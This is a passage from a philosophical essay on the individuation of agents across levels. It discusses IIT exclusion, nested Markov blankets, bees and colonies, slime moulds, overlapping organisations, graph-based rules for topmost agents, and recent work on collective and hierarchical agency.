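Interests may also count more than once. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, discusses two arguments of this kind about persons and conscious minds. Trenton Merricks argued that if persons overlapped, every haircut would be a murder, because it would destroy a person who consisted partly of that hair. Simon argued that someone with more neurons would contain more overlapping minds and so have a higher moral status. Both thought these results absurd. Roelofs and Sebo reply that perhaps only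 experiences matter morally, in which case a single pain counts once, however many subjects share it. A similar reply works when two agents share one interest. But a colony's interest in having enough honey for the winter differs from a worker's interest in her next meal, so counting both would not be double counting.

Counting only one level avoids these problems but creates another. Suppose we score each region by its weakest internal cut and, where regions share cells, keep only the one with the highest score. Take four cells in a ring, with a link $a$–$b$ of strength 10, links $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ of strength 7, and a link $c$–$d$ of strength $t$. A fifth cell, $e$, has a link of strength 1 to $c$. Dividing the pair $ab$ cuts one link of strength 10, so the pair scores 10. Dividing the ring cuts at least two links. If $t$ is below 7, the weakest two are $c$–$d$ and one of the links of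 strength 7, so the ring scores $7+t$.

| Strength of $c$–$d$ | Score of $ab$ | Score of $abcd$ | Highest score only | Cohesion rule | Thin-boundary rule (without single cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | $ab$, then $cd$ | $ab$, $abcd$ | $ab$, $abcd$ |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | $abcd$ | $abcd$ | $ab$, $abcd$ |

Strengthening the link between $c$ and $d$ stops $ab$ from counting as an agent, although nothing has changed in $a$, in $b$, or in any link to either of them. The cohesion rule, which also depends on larger sets, has the same weakness. The thin-boundary rule doesn't, because a link between two elements outside a region doesn't affect the boundary capacity of that region or its parts. It therefore counts $ab$ as an agent both before and after the change.

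### Exclusion

Under the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, only one of several overlapping sets counts. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, illustrate this with three units, A, B and C. In the state they consider, A and B together have an integrated information of 0.17, A alone has 0.04, and all three have 0.13, so only the pair counts. In a larger system, one picks the set with the highest integrated information, discards every set that overlaps with it, and repeats this with the rest. No set picked this way contains another, so a colony and a bee in it cannot both count.

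The argument for exclusion starts from experience. Someone who wakes up and sees their bedroom has an experience with definite limits. It includes the whole scene, not just the left half, and leaves out the wall behind their head. Albantakis and colleagues infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a definite set of units. They pick out this set by the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and use integrated information to measure how far a set exists as one thing.

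The step from definite experiences to a single winning set is weak. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* objects that an experience can be exclusive even if the mechanism behind it produces more than one piece of integrated information. Two overlapping sets could also each have an experience with definite limits. The principle about what exists the most rules this out, but someone who accepts overlapping minds has no reason to accept that principle.

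The argument also doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent needn't have any experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* treats the agency of groups and their consciousness as separate questions. Christian List used integrated information theory to deny that groups are conscious, but the paper argues that a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. Even if List is right, a firm and its employees could all be agents while only the employees were conscious. An exclusion rule for agents therefore needs a different argument, perhaps that each action should have only one author.

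Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, develops the main objection to exclusion. Your height is intrinsic because changing your surroundings alone can't change it, whereas being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic because you lose that status when someone taller walks in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, but having the most integrated information is extrinsic. Mørch imagines ten brains connected in a grid, which has far less integrated information than any one of the brains. As more brains are added, the grid's score slowly rises while each brain's score stays the same. At some point, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid's score exceeds theirs. Under exclusion, every person in the grid then stops being conscious as an individual, including people so far away that the last connection has had no effect on their brains.

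Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, replied that if the connections are at all noisy, the grid's score will eventually stop rising. Real connections are always noisy, so a grid of brains might never overtake a brain. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that even in practice a grid might overtake conscious things that are less integrated than brains.

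Another reply is to accept that consciousness is extrinsic. Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- Consciousness consists in more basic properties.

Suppose that consciousness consists in having a certain structure. If a brain has that structure, the same brain minus one neuron usually has it too, so both should be conscious, even though they overlap almost entirely. To prevent this, we could require that a conscious system not be part of a larger system with the structure, but then whether a system is conscious depends on what lies outside it. The alternatives to exclusion therefore have a similar problem, though they may solve it differently.

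For agents, the first claim is easier to give up. The loop-crossing condition already makes agency depend on the surroundings, since influence has to leave the agent and return, but the agent itself takes part in those exchanges. In the grid, a person could go on working, talking and planning exactly as before, yet cease to be an agent only because a larger system had overtaken them. This is hard to believe and counts strongly against using exclusion to find agents.

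Exact ties are another problem. If $c$–$d$ has a strength of 3 in the ring, both $ab$ and $abcd$ score 10. As Mørch explains in the 2025 paper, the latest version of integrated information theory requires a unique maximum, so tied sets all fail and a set with a lower score takes their place. If we applied this rule to agents, $ab$ would stop counting as an agent just because its score happened to equal that of $abcd$.

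### Nearly coinciding candidates

A bee also contains many things that are almost the whole bee, such as the bee without one leg. The philosopher Peter Unger called this the problem of the many. In his example, a cloud without one of its molecules would still have everything it takes to be a cloud, so there seem to be countless clouds where we see one. A laminar family can contain both the bee and the bee without the leg, since one lies inside the other.

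One solution is to treat properties such as being a cat as maximal, meaning that large parts of a cat are not themselves cats. A cat's body without its tail isn't a cat while the tail is attached, but would be if the cat lost the tail, so on this view being a cat is extrinsic. Mørch reports that Ted Sider, replying to Merricks, was willing, for this kind of reason, to give up the claim that consciousness is intrinsic. Unger doubted that maximality helps with clouds, because it's vague which molecules belong to a cloud, so there are many candidates for the largest one. Mørch thinks this objection fails against a theory with a precise measure. David Lewis suggested that we can count the candidates as one because they overlap almost completely.

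We could instead keep the smallest candidate. This would make the property intrinsic, because whether something is the smallest depends only on its own parts. But Mørch points out that it conflicts with how children develop. As a child's brain grew, the smallest part with the right structure would usually stay the same size, so the child's consciousness couldn't grow with it. If we applied this rule to agents, we would tend to count living cells, or even smaller things, as agents, but no animals.

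Maximality rules out the bee minus a leg, but it doesn't choose between the bee and the colony, because one bee is a tiny part of a colony. The bee and the bee minus a leg share nearly all their parts, go to the same places and pursue the same food, so we lose nothing by following Lewis and counting them as one. A bee and her colony, however, differ in size, behaviour and lifespan. Exclusion treats both pairs as competing, overlapping regions, but only the bee and the bee minus a leg look like one thing counted more than once.

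### Nested blankets and the size of goals

Many biologists and philosophers accept that agents exist at several levels. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), which builds on work by Kirchhoff, Palacios and others, describes living things as Markov blankets inside Markov blankets, from cells up to societies. Events at a higher level are larger and slower, and they both arise from and constrain the faster events below.

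The seven-cell network gives a simple example, if each cell's state depends only on the cells linked to it. Cells $a$ and $c$ screen off $b$ from everything else, and $d$ and $f$ screen off $e$. One level up, $a$ and $f$ screen off the triangles' other four cells from $g$. The outer blanket is thus made up of parts of the inner ones, much as the skin is made up of cells that have their own membranes.

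As the overlapping regions $abcd$ and $cdef$ showed, though, blankets need not form a neat hierarchy. A rock can also have a blanket, so nested blankets don't necessarily mean nested agents. Friston's simulated soup of particles has a single blanket at each time step, and Biehl objects that even if the method defined several, it would offer no way to decide what happens when they collide. A theory of levels needs an answer, because some larger agents form through collisions and mergers.

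Goals may be a better guide than blankets to which level counts. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) compares individuals by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A goal here is a preferred state that a system steers towards, so having one doesn't require awareness. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices over a century, a goal that outlasts them. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits over a few minutes. When many cells share electrical signals, they can together pursue a goal that none of them has alone, such as rebuilding an axolotl's lost limb.

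Experiments on newts show how a goal can belong to the larger level. In cross-section, the wall of a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells. When researchers gave the cells extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger, and fewer of them joined to make a tubule of the same form. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around on itself, leaving a channel in the middle. The tubule kept its form although the number of cells and their behaviour changed, which would be hard to explain from any one cell's usual task. This is evidence for steering at the level of the tissue, but not that the tissue has anything like a plan.

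This approach also makes the bee's landing less puzzling. Her muscle cells respond to nerve signals, she is looking for nectar, and the colony is building up its stores. These three activities need not change together. If the colony had plenty of nectar but lacked water, she might go to a pond instead, while her muscle cells would respond to nerve signals just as before. Calling the cells, the bee and the colony each an author of the landing therefore gives different information about it.

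We can't always rank agents by the size of their goals, though. Pezzulo and Levin say that the light cone has many dimensions, which needn't grow together. A honey bee can navigate over long distances but may look only a short way into the future, so another animal could look further ahead than the bee but navigate over shorter distances. We also have to identify a system before we can measure its goals, so we can use the light cone to compare candidate regions but not to find them.

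### A main agent with agents inside it

Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, accepts that agency exists at many levels but looks for one main agent. She defines biological agency as the control processes by which living things sense, store and use information to obtain what their metabolism needs. In a large organism, these processes must also go on in cells, groups of cells and organs, because some activities, such as an immune response, depend on local adjustments that no central controller directs. Yet one whole, which Mann calls the agential individual, is the main thing that deals with the environment and persists as its parts change.

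To find the main agent, she asks whose survival the parts ultimately serve. An animal's cells sometimes destroy themselves in a controlled way that helps the animal survive, so the animal is the main agent. A part that stops serving the whole may no longer belong to it, so a cancer cell could be inside an animal's body without being part of the agent.

Mann applies the test to honey bees. In her view, a worker's main goals are the survival and reproduction of the hive, so the hive, not the worker, is the agential individual. The worker is still an organism, which Mann defines as a body whose parts depend on one centred network of metabolic reactions. Honeypot ants are an even clearer case. Up to half of their workers store food in their swollen abdomens and spend their lives hanging from the roof of the nest to feed the others. Each is an organism, but Mann compares its role in the colony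 to that of a fat cell in a mammal. She admits that male honey bees are a harder case, since it isn't clear that they put the hive before themselves.

Separating organisms from agential individuals solves a problem with exclusion in biology. Some definitions of an organism imply that a true part of a larger organism can't also be an organism. In Peter Godfrey-Smith's graded version, the part is an organism to a lesser degree. So if the hive is an organism, a honey bee is much less of one than a solitary blue-banded bee, although their bodies are very similar. Under Mann's definition, both bees are organisms, and they differ only in whose survival they work for.

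Her account also avoids the worst feature of the grid of brains, because whether a worker bee serves the hive depends mainly on how its own control processes work. A distant bee can't change the worker's status by joining the hive. A worker that isn't the main agent still has agency and some goals of its own.

The difficulty is in ranking goals. A woman who would die for her children puts their survival before her own, but it would be odd to call the family the main agent and her just a part of it. Mann could reply that her other goals don't all serve the family, whereas nearly everything a worker bee does serves the hive. We would then need to know how much of an individual's behaviour has to serve the larger whole, which is likely to be a matter of degree. Most employees would leave a firm before they would die for it, so by this test they remain main agents and the firm, if it is an agent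 at all, is a lesser one.

### Levels relative to a description

A third position is that no level counts in itself, because every answer depends on how we describe the system. Abel and colleagues argue that we have to make four choices before judging whether something is an agent. The first is where to draw its boundary. The second is how to decide where an action comes from. We could say that a wall hit by a wrecking ball acts by falling over, though it seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator. The third is what counts as really having a goal. Any system can be described as maximising a reward that is zero for every outcome, so we can't identify a goal from behaviour alone. The fourth is what counts as adapting. If a program always gives the same response to the same input, we can say that it adapts because its responses vary with the input, or that it doesn't because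 its rule never changes.

*A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* objects that defining agency relative to a frame makes it a property of a perspective instead of the system, so it can't be an objective feature of anything. But something can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agents, and without one, two people who use different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree.

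Clark makes a more modest claim in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, a reply to Jakob Hohwy. Hohwy places the boundary of the mind at the sensory receptors and at the points, mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's commands leave it. Clark agrees that organisms have Markov blankets but says that these pick out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Blankets can nest, an agent's boundaries can change, and researchers emphasise different boundaries depending on what they want to explain.

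For example, Clark describes an experiment in which people whose faces had been made rigid by Botox took longer to read emotional sentences. A later study found the opposite effect when a gel increased the feedback from people's faces. The normal process of understanding such sentences seems to run partly through the face. Someone studying this process has good reason to draw a boundary that includes the face, while someone studying what the brain can infer from its inputs has reason to draw one around the brain. On Clark's view, both boundaries exist, and only the choice between them depends on the researcher's interests.

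Much therefore remains objective. Once we fix the cells, the links and the rule, everyone calculates the same regions. Some results also hold under every sensible description, such as that half a bacterium and a distant speck of water aren't one agent. It's also a matter of fact which description better predicts a given event. Treating a swarm of bees as an agent with preferences about nest sites may help us predict where it will settle, but it's better to treat a single bee as the agent when predicting whether it will visit a particular flower. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a principle for choosing frames.

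When the aim is prediction, it is reasonable to choose the most useful level, but usefulness shouldn't decide whose interests matter. An employer might predict a factory's output well by treating its workers as replaceable parts, but the workers would still be agents with interests that the employer could harm.

### Agents that share parts

So far, the levels have been nested. But Ann might work for two firms that have nothing else in common. Both firms contain Ann, and neither contains the other, so no laminar family can include both. In the tree of a laminar family, each member has at most one member directly above it, and Ann would need two. To make her fit, we would have to leave out one firm, remove her from one, or merge the two, and each option would misdescribe the situation.

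Living things share parts too. A fungus can exchange nutrients with two trees through their roots, so if each tree together with the fungus counts as an agent, the two agents overlap. In her 2025 paper, Mørch mentions the Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and share part of their brains. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista can see through one of Tatiana's. Several philosophers take this as evidence that the twins' consciousness partly overlaps. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same eye could give rise to a separate experience in each twin. Either way, the twins are clearly both agents, and their bodies share parts.

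López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, describe the blankets of living systems as a heterarchy, an arrangement with no single top-to-bottom order, in which some blankets nest and others partly overlap. They treat blankets as modelling tools and don't regard every one as a real boundary. What matters to them is whether the system keeps rebuilding the structures its own activity depends on, as an organism does. This criterion could rule out many arbitrary overlaps while still allowing some.

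The simplest remedy is to allow agents to overlap. But then we can no longer rely on laminarity to keep the list of agents short, so we need another condition to exclude regions such as half a brain and some air. Counting also becomes harder. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number, and the same may be true of agents that share most of their parts. Ann's case is still easy to count, because there are two firms and she is one person. If we add up interests, we should count hers once, not once for each firm.

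Another remedy, splitting roles from bodies, only moves the overlap. Ann's role at each firm becomes a separate cell, so the firms no longer share anything. But Ann consists of both roles, so she now shares one cell with each firm, and neither she nor either firm contains the other.

The two three-person committees with the same chair show what happens under the rules that guarantee laminarity. Keep the links of strength 3 within each committee, but replace the chair with two roles, one on each committee, joined by a link of strength $s$, and ignore any weak links to other people. Each committee then has a boundary capacity of $s$, while an ordinary member has a capacity of 6. The chair as a whole has a capacity of 12, and each of her roles has a capacity of $6+s$. The thin-boundary rule therefore gives

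$$\text{both committees qualify if } s<6,\qquad \text{the chair qualifies if } 6+s>12,\ \text{that is, } s>6$$

The cohesion rule gives the same thresholds. The rules can recognise the committees or the chair, but never both, and they recognise neither if $s$ is exactly 6. Since the same brain performs both roles, the link between them is presumably very strong, so the rules would recognise the chair and reject the committees. Splitting roles works only if we put bodies in one laminar family and organisations in another, as Mann does when she separates organisms from agential individuals. Even then, a merger or joint venture between firms could make the organisations overlap again.

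We could also deny that one of the wholes is an agent. This is reasonable for a pair such as a tree and its fungus if the two merely trade and nothing they do serves the pair. It's much less reasonable for Ann's firms, which may be alike in every relevant way. Rejecting only one would be arbitrary. Rejecting both because they share an employee would make a firm's status as an agent depend on whether an employee had a second job.

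For organisations, it seems best to allow overlap and to treat laminarity as a property of only some collections, such as an animal with its organs and living cells. The levels then no longer form a single sequence, since Ann has two agents directly above her, neither of which is above the other.

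## When there are several topmost agents

An agent is topmost if it isn't part of any larger agent. If no larger agent contains either of Ann's two firms, both are topmost. No definition so far guarantees that a system has just one topmost agent, and the loop-crossing condition makes this impossible in any finite substrate. A single topmost agent would be convenient because it would contain all the others, as an army contains its regiments and soldiers, and one could then say that the system serves that agent's goals.

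### Why the loop-crossing condition never gives just one

The whole substrate contains everything, but it is never an agent, because no feedback loop can leave it and come back.

A finite substrate with any agents has at least two topmost ones, so no single agent contains all the others. To see why, suppose that $T$ is the only topmost agent. Because the substrate is finite, every agent then lies inside $T$. Any cell on a loop with other cells is an agent by itself, because a single cell is connected and the loop leaves it and returns. So $T$ contains every cell on every such loop. But then no loop crosses the boundary of $T$, so $T$ isn't an agent, contrary to the assumption.

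If the substrate is connected and all its links are two-way, a topmost agent leaves out exactly one cell, which can be any cell whose removal leaves the rest connected. A connected region that leaves out two or more cells can't be topmost, because at least one of those cells has a link to the region, and adding it gives a larger connected region that still leaves something out and is therefore a larger agent. In the seven-cell network, removing any one cell leaves the other six connected, so there are seven topmost agents, and any two of them share five cells. In the drop of water, a topmost agent would consist of the bacterium and all the water except one tiny cube.

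With one-way links, smaller regions can be topmost. In the four-cell example, with links $a \to b$, $b \to c$, $c \to a$ and $c \to d$, the topmost agents are $\{a,c,d\}$, $\{b,c,d\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. We can't add $c$ to $\{a,b\}$ because the region would then contain the whole loop, and we can't add $d$ alone because it has no link to $a$ or $b$.

If the substrate is infinite and connected by two-way links, and every agent must be finite, there is no topmost agent, because one can always add another neighbouring cell. In *agent ontology a constraint based approach*, Bartha assumes finite agents in a practically infinite space, though his bottleneck requirement would often prevent an agent from growing one cell at a time. Even with a preference for weak boundaries, there may be no topmost agent. In an endless row of cells where each link is weaker than the one before, the first cell, the first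 two, the first three and so on all satisfy the thin-boundary rule, so each of these agents is contained in a larger one.

### Topmost regions under the thin-boundary rule

Under the thin-boundary rule, which compares a region's boundary with those of its smaller parts, every single cell qualifies. In a finite substrate, every cell therefore belongs to some topmost region. The rule allows only nested or disjoint regions, so topmost regions can't overlap. They therefore partition the substrate. Since none of them is the whole substrate, there are again at least two. In the seven-cell network they are $abcdef$ and $g$.

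If we require an agent to have at least two cells, $g$ no longer qualifies and $abcdef$ is the only topmost agent. The cohesion rule, which requires a region to be harder to cut in two than any larger set containing it, gives the same result. But this result depends on $w$, the strength of the bridge between $c$ and $d$, which has been 3 so far. The table shows which regions of two or more cells qualify for other values of $w$.

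| Strength of the bridge, $w$ | Thin-boundary rule | Cohesion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | $abc$, $def$ | $abc$, $def$ |
| above 1, up to 2 | $abc$, $def$, $abcdef$ | $abc$, $def$ |
| above 2, below 5 | $abc$, $def$, $abcdef$ | $abc$, $def$, $abcdef$ |
| from 5, below 6 | $abcdef$ | $abc$, $def$, $abcdef$ |
| exactly 6 | $abcdef$ | $abcdef$ |
| above 6 | $cd$, $abcdef$ | $cd$, $abcdef$ |

The region $abcdef$ has a boundary capacity of 2, from its two links to $g$, while each triangle has a capacity of $w+1$. The thin-boundary rule therefore admits $abcdef$ only if $w$ exceeds 1, meaning that the bridge is stronger than one triangle's link to $g$. For the cohesion rule, the weakest cut of $abcdef$ is the bridge, as long as $w$ is below 6. The weakest cut of the whole substrate separates $g$ and has strength 2, as long as $w$ is at least 1. The cohesion rule therefore admits $abcdef$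 only if $w$ exceeds 2, meaning that the bridge is stronger than both triangles' links to $g$ combined.

When $w$ is 1.5, the thin-boundary rule gives one topmost agent with two smaller agents inside it, while the cohesion rule gives two topmost agents. The two smaller agents are like shopkeepers who do more business with each other than either does with outsiders, but less than the two of them do with outsiders in total. The thin-boundary rule measures exposure to the outside, and the pair would be less exposed together than either shopkeeper was alone. But the pair would still be easier to split than the surrounding economy. It seems better to call them partly merged than to insist on a number of agents, since nothing in the network changes suddenly when $w$ reaches 1 or 2.

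The triangles stop qualifying as agents once the bridge reaches a strength of 5 under one rule and 6 under the other, although none of the links within them has changed. Merging here therefore happens in two stages, in which a larger agent forms around the two smaller ones and the smaller ones later stop counting as agents.

### Slime moulds and tumours

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* merges in this way as part of its normal life. *Oscillatory cAMP cell-cell signalling persists during multicellular Dictyostelium development* describes how single amoebae live in leaf litter and feed on bacteria until the food runs out. Up to a million starving cells then gather into a mound, which becomes a migrating slug and finally a stalk with a head of spores. The cells use a chemical, cAMP, to gather. A cell that detects a high concentration of cAMP releases its own pulse, so a wave spreads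 through the population and the cells move towards its source.

De Palo, Yi and Endres (2017), in *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication in Dictyostelium discoideum*, asked whether the cells follow a leader or each other. One cell's random deviations from the common direction would affect its neighbours, and so be correlated with theirs, only if the cells followed each other. De Palo and colleagues compared simulations of up to 1,200 cells with microscope films of real ones. The evidence favoured the cells following each other. Before the cells formed streams, their directions were almost uncorrelated even at short distances, but the correlations rose sharply once streaming began.

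De Palo and colleagues compare this change to a phase transition, such as a metal becoming magnetic as it cools, with cell density taking the place of temperature. In the simulations, correlations during streaming followed the same curve for every number of cells once distances were scaled to match, so larger groups communicated over longer distances. The change resembles the effect of strengthening the bridge in the seven-cell network, where only the rule's verdict changes suddenly. In the slime mould, the cells' behaviour also changes suddenly, which favours counting a new agent.

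The slug also has a feedback loop of its own. According to *From environmental sensing to developmental control*, slugs find their way to the soil surface by responding to light and warmth, although they have no sense organs. The rounded front of the slug acts as a lens that focuses light on its far side. The cells there speed up their metabolism and produce more ammonia, which inhibits the cAMP signals that organise the slug's movement. This movement in turn changes the light that reaches the slug. A single amoeba could not steer in this way, because the shape of the whole slug forms the lens.

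The slug is a new agent by the causal test for identity over time, because it doesn't depend mainly on any one of the cells that formed it. *Regulation of aggregate size and pattern by adenosine and caffeine* explains that cells at the slug's front later die and become the stalk, while the rest become spores, and the species returns to living as single cells. So the number of topmost agents goes from perhaps a million to one and back to many, without any cell changing from one category of matter to another.

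Cancer may be a case of splitting that the body doesn't survive. Michael Levin, the biologist who measures agents by the size of their goals, interprets it as cells breaking away from the larger agent. When they stop sharing electrical signals with their neighbours, they go back to pursuing goals on the scale of a single cell and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. In the network, this would correspond to weakening the bridge until the triangles separate. But a tumour still draws blood and nutrients from the body, so its physical links to it may remain strong. A rule that adds up all influences could therefore count the tumour as part of the larger agent. To detect the split, we would need to count only the signals that coordinate the cells, or look at how the cells use what they receive.

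### Coupled agents described as one

Researchers in active inference, which applies Friston's free energy principle to perception and action, have tried to state generally when several agents form a larger one. De Vries's *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) brings together earlier results by Friston and others. The paper starts with agents that each have internal, sensory and active states, and divides the sensory and active states into those that face the other agents and those that face the world outside the group. If two sailors share a boat, what they say to each other and the air that carries it become internal states of the pair. What they see of the sea and what they do with the sails become the pair's Markov blanket.

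De Vries gives three conditions under which one can describe such a group as a single active-inference agent:

- The agents influence each other only through their sensory and active states and the surroundings they share, never directly from one agent's internal states to another's.
- Each agent's own inference runs faster than the exchanges between agents, so that one can average over the fast changes and describe the group by a few slow variables.
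- The group and its environment settle into a steady state, in which the probabilities of their joint states stay constant.

He says that the first condition ensures that the group has a blanket. But a missing direct link doesn't guarantee independence, as the three-variable chain showed, so the group's blanket is a further assumption, or at best an approximation. The conditions also start from agents that someone has already identified, and they allow us to describe the group as one agent but don't require it. If three sailors met the conditions both as a trio and in every pair, we could describe the trio or any of the three overlapping pairs inside it as an agent, and the conditions wouldn't determine how many agents there are.

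Even when a group does count as an agent, its beliefs need not resemble those of its members. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated groups with a fixed Markov blanket that chose repeatedly among three options with different probabilities of reward. They then inferred each group's generative model (its assumptions about how its observations come about) from its behaviour, as psychologists do with human subjects. Even in this simple task, the group's model was not related to the members' models in a straightforward way. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) reports an exact match between individual and collective inference for one specially designed type of agent, but small changes to the agents or their interactions broke the match.

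The members may not need to infer anything. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish that prefer dark water. Each fish swims faster where it is lighter and reacts to its neighbours, but none estimates where the water gets darker. The differences in speed across the school contain that information, and Heins built a model that extracts it. For a school of 64, the model's estimate matched the true direction at the school's centre with a score of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When he shuffled the speeds of nearby fish, the accuracy of the local estimates fell to almost zero.

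For 256 fish, agreement at the centre was only 0.54, partly because the direction varies across such a large school. The model was also overconfident for large schools. With 128 fish, its squared errors averaged about three times what it predicted. Heins hypothesizes that the school's movements carry out this inference. The results show that an observer can extract a direction from the school and use it to help predict where the school will go, but they don't show that the school believes anything.

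### Whether a group has a goal

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if we can correctly predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational agent with a goal, even after someone intervenes on its members. One of their concerns is that several simple AI systems might form such an agent without anyone intending it.

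Their first example is the learning system with an actor and a critic, in which Kenton and colleagues found two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. The actor aims for a high rating from the critic and the critic aims for accurate predictions, so neither aims for the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model, in which a single agent maximises the reward, still gives the right predictions under every intervention it covers. The two models are therefore compatible, and the actor and critic together have the goal of maximising the reward, although neither has it alone.

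They also prove that a group isn't an agent in more than a trivial sense if none of its members ever changes its policy in response to changes in how the rest of the system works. The proof assumes that the coarse model can represent the change and loses no information about what the group's decision depends on. The simulated fish follow fixed rules, and would keep following them if darkness became harmful. So if the other assumptions hold for the school, it isn't an agent by this test, even though one can describe it as inferring where the water is darker.

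In a larger example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from some pollution by their own country but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those from simply predicting that nothing would change:

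| How a country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| median of the votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| a randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

So the same citizens can form something very like an agent under one voting rule and not under another. To tell whether people share a goal, we need to know how their choices combine as well as how strongly they influence each other. The third result is harder to interpret, because nobody could predict which citizen would be chosen, and because the neural network that translated citizens' preferences into a country's preferences may not have found the best translation.

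### Choosing one topmost agent

When topmost agents don't overlap, each is part of the others' environment. Two bacteria looking for sugar in the same drop are competitors, because each uses up sugar the other could have had. We may be able to predict that the sugar will run out, but neither bacterium is trying to make that happen, and no larger agent is either. Flint's sealed chamber of builders is a similar case. A system can therefore have a predictable outcome, and its agents can compete or trade, without the system having a goal of its own.

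Under the bare loop-crossing condition, each of the seven topmost agents in the seven-cell network leaves out just one cell. That cell is the agent's entire environment, and the other six topmost agents all contain it. It's hard to see what it would mean for such agents to compete or cooperate, which is another reason to prefer a stricter rule.

One way to get a single answer is to choose the largest topmost agent. This fails under the bare condition with two-way links, because all the topmost agents leave out one cell and so have the same size. Under the stricter rules it can give an answer, but a poor one. For example, it would choose a boulder over the lizard on it because the boulder is larger, even though the lizard doesn't serve the boulder's goals.

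Choosing the region with the highest score seems more promising, but whether it works depends on the score. The regions $abcdef$ and $g$ share a boundary, so their boundary capacity is the same. Their weakest internal cuts differ, at 3 for $abcdef$ and 0 for $g$. But if the bridge has a strength of 1 or less, $abc$ and $def$ are both topmost, and any score based on the links is equal for both, because swapping $a$ with $f$, $b$ with $e$ and $c$ with $d$ gives the same network. In less symmetrical networks one region may score highest, but its lead could be so small that a slight change elsewhere reverses it, as under the exclusion rule of integrated information theory.

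The remaining option is to add a criterion, such as which agent adapts when its effects change, or whose survival the parts serve. This can exclude the boulder and separate a person from a thermostat, but it won't always leave only one agent, since two similar bacteria will both pass or both fail. Sometimes it helps to ask a narrower question. If a lorry damages a wall, we can ask which firm sent it, and there may be a single answer even if the economy has thousands of topmost agents. That identifies the agent responsible for one event, but it doesn't tell us which agent's goals the whole economy serves.

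### A theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs, thinks that relations between agents on different levels need their own mathematical theory. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), he explains that game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people, two companies or two countries, but that there is no equally good theory of how a company relates to its employees.

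His main example is a cult. The members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but they say they approve of what they are doing. Their preferences now match the group's, so describing them by their preferences reveals no conflict. By contrast, belonging to a family that works well makes its members more capable of pursuing their own aims. Power can also shift too far towards the parts, until the larger agent weakens or falls apart. Kulveit describes cancer as a part that violates its contract with the whole, while Filan suggests that the tumour may be a new larger agent.

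Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* sets out requirements for a theory of nested agents. The theory should describe agents at every level as the same type of object, so that it can be applied again to agents made of those agents. It should represent their beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. It should also be able to describe conflicts between levels. Voting theory fails the first requirement because it turns voters' preferences into a decision or a contract, which isn't the same type of object as a voter. Markets do better, since prices affect traders and traders affect prices, but Kulveit doubts that markets can represent enough kinds of relationship.

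He has no settled test for whether a collection of agents is itself an agent. In practice, he considers whether attributing beliefs and goals to the collection helps to predict it. A reader who reviewed the post suggested a stricter test, under which a group has collective intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make its joint choice better than every alternative. Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose the coin. Each may have had a reason to, for instance if each believed the other could predict and exploit a definite choice. But together they get each of the four possible results with probability 1/4. If the pair valued one result most, they could have chosen it directly, and if they valued all four equally, tossing the coins was no better than any other choice. So the pair can lack collective intent even when each person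 acts with intent.

Kulveit also distinguishes being higher in the hierarchy from being more powerful. A university's tea appreciation society is a level above its members, but has little agency compared with most of them. They can ignore it, leave it or close it down. So even if one topmost agent contained all the others, we would still have to find out whether they served its goals or it served theirs.
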